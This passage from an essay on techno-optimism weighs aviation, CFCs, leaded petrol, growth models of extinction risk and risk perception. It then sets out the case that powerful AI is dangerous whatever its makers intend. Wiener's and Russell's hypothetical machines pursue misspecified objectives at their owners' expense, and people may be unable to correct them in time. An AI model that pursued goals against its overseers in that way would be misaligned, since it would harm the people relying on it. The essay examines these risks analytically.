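Leaded petrol fits the principle less well, because Yandell Henderson knew about the danger in 1925 and the people in charge did not act. Deutsch could reply that they didn't know how to run a government that heeds such warnings. That may be true, but an inventor can't supply that knowledge. Deutsch and the astronomer Martin Rees disagreed on roughly this point in a 2015 debate, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*. Rees was optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics.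 Deutsch himself told Horgan that he worries most about followers of evil ideologies getting weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody has a plan for defending against this.

### Whether AI would prevent more disasters than it causes

An essayist in the online magazine Persuasion applies to AI the claim that more technology can repair the harm technology does. The essayist thinks the usual warnings about AI sound much more plausible with "save humanity" in place of "destroy humanity". People could use AI to design a deadly virus, but they could also use it to design a vaccine against that virus, and AI might help with asteroids, climate change and failing supply chains. The essayist still wants independent experts to test and approve the most powerful systems.

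AI could reduce many threats and still raise the total risk, because the threats differ enormously in size. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural events such as asteroid impacts have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. An AI that removed all of this risk for a century would still raise the total if it added a 1 in 1,000 risk of its own.

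The argument is stronger for dangers that people create. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes its figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human causes and 1 in 50 from other human causes. Together these total about 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for AI. If a safe superintelligent AI could end the other dangers, building it sooner would spare us some of them, but it would also leave less time to work out how to make the AI safe.

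Suppose the 8 per cent were spread evenly over the century. An AI that arrived ten years earlier and ended all the other dangers would remove about 0.8 percentage points of risk. Hurrying would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk from AI by less than that, for example from 10 to 10.7 per cent. Ord's figures are one person's judgement, but they suggest that a small increase in the risk from AI would cancel the benefit of hurrying.

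### Why flying became safer

Commercial aviation is probably the best example of people correcting a dangerous technology. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a flight will die in an accident or attack, and MIT News' *Study* reports their results.

| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
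| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer in half a century. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* notes that the risk fell by 42 per cent between the last two periods. In June 2025 an Air India jet still crashed in Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board. But with roughly five billion boardings a year, a rate of one death per 13.7 million boardings implies about 365 deaths a year, so one such crash doesn't show that the trend has ended.

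The study measured the improvement but did not test its causes. Barnett suggests a combination of better equipment, extensive training and rigorous work by bodies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The differences between countries support him. Passengers died 36.5 times as often per boarding in the group of countries with the worst records as in the group with the best. Airlines worldwide fly Boeing and Airbus jets, so aircraft design can't explain most of this gap, although older fleets and poorer airports may explain part of it.

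Repairing the harm can take investigation and law as well as new technology, as aircraft collision warnings show. In August 1986, an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Engineers had worked on automatic collision avoidance for decades, and the FAA already had a system in development. After the accident, investigators established what had gone wrong, and Congress required airlines to install the system.

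Investigators can do this because a crash is easy to notice, leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and destroys one aircraft out of thousands. International rules also require them to look for causes without assigning blame, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. Even this system can respond too slowly, as when regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash.

### How governments replaced CFCs

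Scientists had to identify the threat to the ozone layer before it failed. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger from CFCs by chemistry in 1974, before anyone had measured serious damage. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers kept making CFCs for refrigerators, foams and solvents. DuPont, the largest producer, had begun looking for substitutes but largely stopped around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely and the substitutes looked expensive.

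In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, from 1996 for rich countries and from 2010 for poorer ones. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for new equipment. Every member of the United Nations has now joined. Regulation also helped bring about the substitutes for CFCs. The prospect of it led DuPont and its competitors to resume their research, because a substitute that costs more than CFCs sells only if customers can't buy CFCs.

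People still had to check that the agreement was being followed. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

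Many manufacturers then replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce those too. CFCs had themselves replaced poisonous refrigerants. Each replacement solved the problem it was meant to solve, but the switch to CFCs exchanged a danger to single households for a danger to the whole planet.

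### What correction requires

In both cases, correction depended on five conditions:

- Somebody notices the harm and traces it to its cause.
- Enough people survive to respond.
- They have time to respond before the worst of the damage.
- Somebody with the power to act has an incentive to do so.
- A remedy exists, or people can find one.

The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out how narrowly the ozone case met these conditions. Industry chose chlorine compounds for reasons unrelated to the ozone layer, and bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had developed similar compounds based on bromine, Crutzen said in his Nobel lecture, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole in every region and season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

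Applying the conditions to a slow harm and a sudden one gives very different results. The sudden harm in this table is a hypothetical engineered virus that spreads as fast as Covid-19 and kills nearly everyone it infects.

| Condition | Leaded petrol | Imaginary virus |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | Experts early, the public decades later | Within weeks |
| People survive | Nearly everyone | Perhaps too few |
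| There is time | Decades | Weeks or months |
| Power and incentive | Producers profited, the victims didn't know | Very strong, but only once it spreads |
| A remedy exists | From the start | Perhaps within a year |

With leaded petrol, incentives delayed the correction. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, a century after Thomas Midgley found the additive. By then millions of people had already died early, and ending sales can't restore anyone's lost IQ points. A believer in the correction claim can still count this as a success because people did eventually fix the problem, which shows that the claim is compatible with a very large amount of harm.

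Time is the main difficulty with the virus. Researchers at Moderna designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the genetic sequence in January 2020, but no Western regulator approved a fully tested vaccine until December, when the official death toll was about 1.5 million. Most of those eleven months went on testing and manufacturing, so an AI that shortened only the design would have saved very little time. An AI that also helped with testing and production could save more, but factories and clinics would still need weeks, and victims might die in that time.

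More technology can repair a harm only if people survive it, and by definition nobody survives extinction. In a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh says that economists mostly study recoverable mistakes. A country can rebuild after a war or repeal a bad policy, but extinction leaves no later generation to repair anything. People must therefore act beforehand, and Leigh explains why too few will pay for it. Future people have the most to lose but can't vote or buy insurance. Each government can hope that others will bear the cost. Companies profit from new capabilities but share the benefits of any safety research with their rivals. Leigh models the risk of extinction as depending on the stock of dangerous capability and the stock of defences, and argues that markets reward adding to the dangerous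 capability more than adding to the defences.

### Trial and error or precaution

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for learning from mistakes. He contrasted anticipation, preventing particular dangers before they occur, with resilience, the ability to cope with whatever does occur. He argued that because nobody can foresee most dangers, a society that spends heavily on anticipation will often guard against the wrong ones. If people had to prove everything safe before trying it, they could try nothing, and would never learn what could have made them safer. Wildavsky also emphasised that the same things usually bring both safety and danger. Vaccines, for example, injure a few people and protect many more, so a rule based only on the injuries would lead to more deaths.

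Andreessen is harsher and calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral". He says it would have stopped nearly all progress since people learned to use fire, and that its inventors meant it to block civilian nuclear power. His history is doubtful, since scholars usually trace the principle to West German clean-air policy in the 1970s. Nuclear power supports his argument much better. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its reactors and electricity prices rose. The economist Matthew Neidell and two colleagues estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that this killed more people than the accident itself.

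Critics and defenders of the precautionary principle often have different versions in mind. If it forbids any action that might cause serious harm, it also forbids closing reactors, which might cause serious harm too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says only that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. American regulators were right to reason in a similar way when they limited lead in petrol before the evidence was complete.

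The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a version of the precautionary principle for extreme cases in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argued that we should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when we have no reliable probabilities, the bolder option could realistically end in disaster, and we care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures. These conditions may well hold for an experiment that makes a deadly virus more contagious in order to publish a paper about it. They arguably did not hold for nuclear power in the 1970s, because the gains mattered a great deal and the alternative was coal.

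Wildavsky's method works when mistakes are small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from, as in aviation. Gardiner's is for cases where a single mistake could leave no chance to try again. The hard cases are technologies that offer enormous gains but might also lead to such a mistake. Andreessen sees enormous gains in AI and says that any slowdown will cause deaths, so he would deny that the benefits lost through caution matter little.

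### When faster growth lowers the risk of extinction

Wildavsky argued that richer societies are safer because they can afford better hospitals, sturdier buildings and more inspectors. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether richer societies are also safer from extinction. They distinguish *state risk*, which comes from living with a technology, as we live with nuclear weapons, from *transition risk*, which comes from introducing one, as when scientists run a new kind of experiment.

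Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage of technology in which the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, after which better technology makes it safe. The chance of extinction is about 9.5 per cent if the stage lasts 100 years, and about 4.9 per cent if people develop technology twice as fast and get through it in 50. If they stop developing technology halfway, the annual risk continues and extinction becomes almost certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if a disaster returned the world to its state in 1924, people would largely relive the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century, and that after enough repeats a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

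Transition risk can give the opposite result. Doubling the pace of invention halves the time needed for a given amount of progress, but it may also raise the risk in each year. If the yearly risk is proportional to the pace raised to the power ζ (zeta), doubling the pace multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ and the cumulative risk over that period by 2^(ζ−1).

| ζ | Yearly risk at double the pace | Cumulative risk |
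|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Half |
| 1 | Twice as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Twice as high |

The top row is pure state risk. In the middle row, each experiment is equally dangerous whenever people run it, so hurrying makes no difference. In the bottom row, haste makes each experiment more dangerous, for example because laboratories skip tests to beat competitors. According to a passage from the newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth then raises transition risk, and the safest pace is limited but above zero as long as some state risk remains.

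All this assumes that a safe stage lies ahead. If it doesn't, catastrophe will come at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a safe stage because they see safety as partly a luxury. When people are poor, another meal matters more than a small reduction in risk. As they grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a sensible government spends a growing share of income on safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, in what economists call a Kuznets curve. In their example, the risk today is 0.1 per cent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run. Leaping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these numbers only for illustration.

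In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive "and may easily be high". This is the most serious argument for the claim that more technology repairs the harm, but it gives little support to Andreessen's version of that claim. In their model, growth reduces risk largely because it leads people to accept severe regulation sooner. They say that if Andreessen opposes strict limits on risky technology, their paper gives no reason to agree with him.

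Their result also requires all technology to advance together. In their example where protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while everything else speeds up, acceleration can reduce the chance of survival from above zero to exactly zero. A race that speeds up AI much more than it speeds up vaccines or safety research would be closer to this example than to their main model.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, another growth economist, imagines an AI that makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. He assumes that stopping its use carries no risk. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six years of their current consumption. In his model, people should keep using the AI as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is above that value, which rises as they get richer.

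If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the ratio is 10, and they should start. If it is 2 per cent, the ratio is 5, and they should never switch the AI on. How long they should continue at 1 per cent depends on how quickly the benefits of extra consumption fade. Under a common assumption, logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, and people would run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the benefits fade faster (a risk aversion of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the yearly risks for illustration.

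The second result expresses Gardiner's condition mathematically, since people who gain little from extra wealth should not risk their lives for it. Longer life is an exception, because people would then be risking life to gain more of it. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones found that if AI halved ordinary death rates, even cautious people would accept a risk of 25 per cent or more. Andreessen's claim that delay causes deaths is therefore relevant, but he would have to compare those deaths with the chance that everyone dies.

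Jones asks which gambles are worth taking, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which pace is safest, so their results don't contradict each other. But their assumptions about stopping matter, because someone who thinks the world is already safe enough will see faster growth as a gamble, while someone who thinks it is already in danger may see growth as the way to safety.

Other work suggests conditions under which growth would fail to repair the harm. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), faster growth raises the yearly risk of extinction if a powerful AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce such risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a programme that advances science by a year, which makes a dangerous period start earlier and last a year longer. To lower extinction risk overall, the programme would also have to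 cut the yearly risk permanently by about 2 per cent. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an earlier version of the growth model objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they become. Wealth alone doesn't guarantee caution, since the United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear warheads while they were growing richer.

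### Protective technologies first

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology. Bostrom proposes a general rule of this kind, *differential technological development*, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The rule keeps the plausible part of the correction claim, that people can invent remedies, and adds that the remedies should arrive before the harm.

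Vitalik Buterin turned the idea into a programme in "My techno-optimism", his 2023 reply to Andreessen. He called it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, with the "d" also standing for decentralised and democratic. He wants faster work on technologies that help people protect themselves without a central authority watching them, such as air filters, early detection of epidemics, software with mathematical proofs of its security, and tools that help readers judge disputed claims. Unlike Bostrom's surveillance system, most of these would be useful even if no catastrophe threatened; air filters, for example, also protect against ordinary flu.

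It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. The drug-discovery model that generated nerve agents began as a tool for medicine, and researchers who design a vaccine may learn how a virus could evade it. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first, whether defender or attacker. It is also hard to ensure that a defence is developed before the attack, because both may depend on the same discovery. Air filters avoid most of these problems, but they protect only the buildings whose owners install them, and Leigh's point about incentives applies to those owners too.

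Speeding up defence may also not be enough if nobody slows the danger. In "d/acc: one year later" (2025), Buterin considered making AI developers and users legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he favoured creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. Manufacturers would have to build this control into the chips beforehand, and rival governments would have to agree on who could refuse permission. Governments took 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper to agree on the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that were much easier to give up than computing power.

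## Why people judge impressive technology to be safe

Most people who feel comfortable with a new technology have judged it quickly, without studying its accident record or asking how anyone would repair the harm it might do. Psychologists have found that people's feelings about a technology influence how risky they think it is. Someone who likes a technology tends to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and someone who dislikes it tends to do the reverse. Psychologists call this shortcut the *affect heuristic*, where "affect" means the feeling that something is good or bad.

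A technology can be both useful and dangerous. A motorcycle gets its rider to work cheaply, and it may also kill her. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suggest that risks and benefits tend to rise together in the world, because societies tolerate a serious risk only when they get something for it. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't measure it. Cigarettes are an obvious exception, and so are vaccines, which bring large benefits at small risk. A person who rates vaccines as useful and safe, and cigarettes as useless and deadly, may be right. It is more suspicious when the people who rate a single technology as more useful also rate it as safer.

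### The experiments on liking and risk

In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) measured the relationship between people's ratings of risk and benefit in two ways. By both measures, people who saw more benefit saw less risk, and this pattern was linked to whether they favoured the activity or technology overall. Feelings could explain the pattern, but people might also have subtracted the risks from the benefits without emotion and given the net result as their answer to both questions.

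Finucane and her colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by putting people under time pressure. They asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risk and benefit of 23 activities and technologies to Australian society, on a scale of one to seven. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. If the pattern came from carefully weighing pros and cons, having less time to do so should have weakened it.

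Time pressure strengthened the link between students' ratings of risk and benefit. The table gives the correlation between the two ratings for several items, where 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they move in exactly opposite directions.

| Item | No time limit | 5.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic drinks | 0.07 | −0.71 |
| Chemical plants | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| Nuclear power plants | −0.07 | −0.30 |
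| Mobile phones | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Average of all 23 items | −0.12 | −0.37 |

With fewer than 30 students in each group, the figures for single items are rough. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each student across the items, the average went only from −0.33 to −0.45, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 20. Encouragingly, though, the middle column shows that for most items, students who could take their time hardly let one rating influence the other.

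The second experiment changed what people knew. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text described either the risk or the benefit as high or low. The low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's safety record and its resident federal inspectors. On a ten-point scale, its readers' average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of the benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention what the electricity was good for.

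Praising the benefits also lowered the perceived risk of all three technologies. This finding bears most directly on techno-optimism, because people usually first hear about a new technology from someone describing its benefits. Playing down the benefits was less effective and did not make nuclear power or preservatives seem riskier.

Many people didn't behave as these averages suggest. The texts shifted the rating they were aimed at in only half of the 657 cases. Within that half, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 per cent of the time, didn't change 31 per cent of the time and moved the wrong way 23 per cent of the time. The full effect therefore appeared in less than a quarter of all cases. Some of those students may also have reached the second rating by reasoning, for example that a government wouldn't station inspectors at useless plants. Finucane and colleagues accept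 that neither experiment rules this out. However, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two well-powered studies that repeated the second experiment with a stricter analysis and again found the main result, a strong inverse relationship, though not in every respect.

All these experiments are about liking, but people can be impressed by something they dread, as most are by a hydrogen bomb. The affect heuristic therefore explains why people think an impressive technology is safe only if they also enjoy it or hope for something from it, as Andreessen plainly does. Students thought nuclear power less useful after reading about its dangers, so the heuristic also works in the other direction. People who detest AI companies may underrate AI's benefits for the same reason that enthusiasts underrate its risks.

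### How the public rates AI

Ratings of AI show the same inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) gave 1,100 people in Germany short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as carrying out medical diagnoses or determining warfare. Statements with higher risk ratings tended to have lower usefulness ratings (a correlation of −0.52). People who saw more risk in AI also generally saw less benefit in it (−0.64).

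The design probably exaggerates both figures. Some of the 71 statements describe harms, such as criminals misusing AI, which hardly anyone would rate as safe or useful. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71, so someone who drew mostly grim statements would look like a pessimist.

Surveys from 2026 show that people can hold both judgements at once. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), about 77 per cent of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots, and about 70 per cent agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks, so at least about 47 per cent must have agreed with both statements. That overlap is probably too large to come only from people who agree with almost any survey statement. Although most respondents were worried, the typical respondent had a mildly favourable view of AI, placing it at 60 on a scale from more harms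 (0) to more benefits (100).

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, expected AI's perceived risks to turn people against its military uses. They surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries that January and measured perceived benefits and risks separately, because someone might rate both high. As they expected, people who saw more benefit in AI were more willing to let armies use it, but so were people who saw more risk. The researchers suggest that some respondents regard military AI as a strategic necessity. Someone may want her own country to have a weapon because she thinks it is terrible. A poll that asks only whether people support a technology therefore doesn't measure how dangerous they believe it to be. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* reports a similarly unexpected result for AI in hospitals, where people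 who perceived more risk had a more favourable attitude.

*Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026) found that teachers in Vietnam and Kazakhstan saw large benefits and small risks in using AI in education, while those in France and most Nordic countries saw smaller benefits and greater risks. Both groups fit the inverse pattern, but teachers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand rated both the benefits and the risks fairly high. These are national averages, so they don't show how any individual teacher thinks.

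People may also mean different things by "risk". *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) criticizes most surveys for asking how risky AI is without asking what the risk consists of. One respondent may be thinking of losing her job and another of human extinction. So although the inverse pattern is a real tendency in how people judge AI, it is weak evidence of what any particular person believes.

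### Researchers who expect good outcomes and fear terrible ones

AI researchers know more about the technology than the public does, and many of them also combine hope with fear. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. About 68 per cent thought that AI able to outperform humans at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes.

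This is consistent, because a technology's most likely outcome can be good while catastrophe remains a real possibility, as with one of the technologies Königs imagines.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024, before most of the AI systems and incidents that people were arguing about when it came out. The results therefore don't show what researchers thought in 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, had doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean was about 18 per cent, and 26 per cent of respondents put the chance at a quarter or more.

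The survey's figures may not reflect what researchers thought in 2024. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If most of those who did not reply share his view, the published figures are too high, possibly by a lot. For example, if the tenth who replied gave an average of 18 per cent and the rest would have given 5 per cent, the average for everyone invited would be about 6 per cent. The missing researchers could also be more worried than those who replied. Portfolio notes that the survey probably under-represents people at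 the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller, more recent poll, in which the website Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. It found that 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, while about 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. At least 12 per cent must therefore have held both views, and the share could be as high as 48 per cent, though the sample is too small to represent the field.

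### Whether warnings are advertisements

Some critics of the AI industry explain such alarm differently, arguing that it makes the product seem more impressive. If a company says its software might end civilisation, customers and investors may conclude that the software must be extraordinary. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology and co-wrote the commentary on Kranzberg's laws, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for a related habit among critics of technology. These critics accept an industry's inflated claims about what its products can do, but describe the results as terrible instead of wonderful.

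A Prospect magazine essay from October 2026 applies this kind of criticism to the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The essayist writes that boosters and doomers "both ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power", and that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. In the same essay, the linguist Emily Bender objects that news coverage treats insiders as credible experts and ignores critics. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives the suspicion some support, recalling that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 that named extinction as a risk of the technology they were selling. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was interviewed for a series in which current and former employees of AI laboratories discuss the dangers. When marketing came up, according to SMARTmania's *Šance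 na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, she encouraged viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her.

The Prospect essayist thinks the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth, and doesn't say the warnings are lies. The essayist also calls the risks from AI "very real" and grants that malicious people could use it to wreak havoc. The essayist's main complaint, which the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe shares, is that talk of extinction distracts governments from regulating the AI that already exists. This argument is about priorities and could be correct even if the danger of extinction were real.

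A motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence of danger. Suppose one in ten products of some kind is dangerous, and a company with a dangerous product warns about it 80 per cent of the time. If companies with safe products give false warnings only 10 per cent of the time, a warning raises the chance that a product is dangerous from 10 to 47 per cent. If false warnings help sell products, and companies with safe products therefore give them 60 per cent of the time, a warning raises the chance only to 13 per cent. If companies warn equally often whether or not the product is dangerous, the chance stays at 10 per cent, and a warning is not evidence either way. A warning would be evidence of safety only if companies warned more often about safe products than about dangerous ones.

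The same reasoning applies to reassurance, which companies have plenty of motives to offer because a frightening product attracts regulators, lawsuits and nervous customers. AECL told a hospital that its radiation machine could not have given an overdose, and the makers of leaded petrol kept selling it after refinery workers had died. Andreessen, who tells people that their fears about AI are unwarranted, runs a firm that invests in it. Coxon himself accused OpenAI and Anthropic of playing down the potential power of their technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If he is right, the marketing theory is wrong about at least these two companies. But he is one former employee, and outsiders can't easily check his account of what the companies believe.

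Whether a warning also works as an advertisement depends on what it warns about. "Our program can break into almost any computer" is a boast as well as a warning, because the danger comes from what the program can do. "We can't reliably control our program" is a much worse advertisement, at least to a bank considering giving the program access to customers' accounts. Danger also doesn't imply that a technology is powerful in general. The overdoses given by the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, would not have convinced anyone that it treated cancer well.

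## The argument that powerful AI is dangerous whatever its makers intend

A warning can be true even if the company that gives it has something to sell, so we have to examine the reasons behind it. The main argument for treating powerful AI as dangerous doesn't assume that anybody is wicked or even unusually careless:

1. An AI system that can reach difficult goals in many fields can do great harm.
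2. What it does depends on its users, its training, whoever obtains a copy and the pressure of competition, as well as on its makers' intentions.
3. Nobody can yet show that all of these will stay harmless.
4. So people should treat such a system as risky until someone shows otherwise.

The opening premise is hard to deny, since a system that can find and repair flaws in a bank's software can also exploit them. People disagree about how much power intelligence brings, but the premise concerns only systems that do reach difficult goals, whether through intelligence or by other means.

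The good intentions of a technology's makers offer limited protection, because other people may get hold of it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, drew this lesson from weapons. Links' *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* quotes his 1947 explanation of why he would not share certain research, which was that once information about a weapon spreads, somebody is practically certain to use it. A finished AI model is a set of computer files, so a thief who copies them has the whole model and may not share its owner's scruples.

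Competition can also defeat good intentions. In Mounk's interview *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby recalls that DeepMind's scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. OpenAI's founders then wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. All three groups may have been sincere, but each added a competitor to the race.

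Suppose each of the five influences in the argument, counting the makers' intentions, had a 95 per cent chance of staying harmless for a decade. If they were independent, the chance that all five would stay harmless would be 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. The figures are invented, and the influences are not really independent, since a company in a hurry may also train its models less carefully. But the example shows why confidence about any single influence isn't enough.

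### Wiener's machines and Samuel's refutation

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) made an early case that a machine's behaviour can depart from its makers' intentions. He attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. His evidence was an IBM program that played draughts. It rated moves by weighting factors such as pieces gained or lost. From time to time it stopped playing, checked which weights went with won games, and adjusted them. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it, using tactics he might not have foreseen.

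In draughts this is harmless, so Wiener imagined a similar machine in charge of nuclear missiles. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because the number it needed would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to practise on a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points. His peacetime example was a bottle factory that its owner had programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

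An off switch helps only if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener granted that people may be able to understand any machine in principle, but they may need longer to understand it than it needs to finish its task. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. If people can't interfere in time, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

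Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts program, published a refutation that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

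But subsidiary intentions are enough to ruin the bottle manufacturer. He set the goal of maximum productivity, and pursuing it produced bottles he couldn't sell. Samuel was right that the goal came from a person, but Wiener worried about consequences that the programmer had not worked out. Samuel's remark about rules also fits today's AI less well. Developers write the procedure that trains a large model, but that procedure sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

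Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) described an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called the fears largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that machines threaten us only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The bottle factory is exactly such an embodiment, so the two men were closer than either admitted. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old technology scares, also says that Wiener's prophecies didn't come true, which is fair for his prediction of mass unemployment. But his warning about control applied only to machines that act too fast for people to correct and whose results are irrevocable, and few machines before 1981 met both conditions.

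### Russell and the missing part of the objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, developed Wiener's point in *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually give a machine an objective and judge it by how fully it achieves that objective. Russell thinks this method will fail for powerful machines because nobody can write down everything people care about. King Midas had this problem when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold as well.

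In 2014 Russell had given a more technical version. If the objective depends on only some of the things a system controls, the system will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, a factory controller might divide 100 units of power between the production line and the filters that clean the factory's waste water. Its score is the number of units that go to production. The owner also wants clean water but forgot to include it in the score.

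| How the controller searches | Average power left for the filters |
|---|---|
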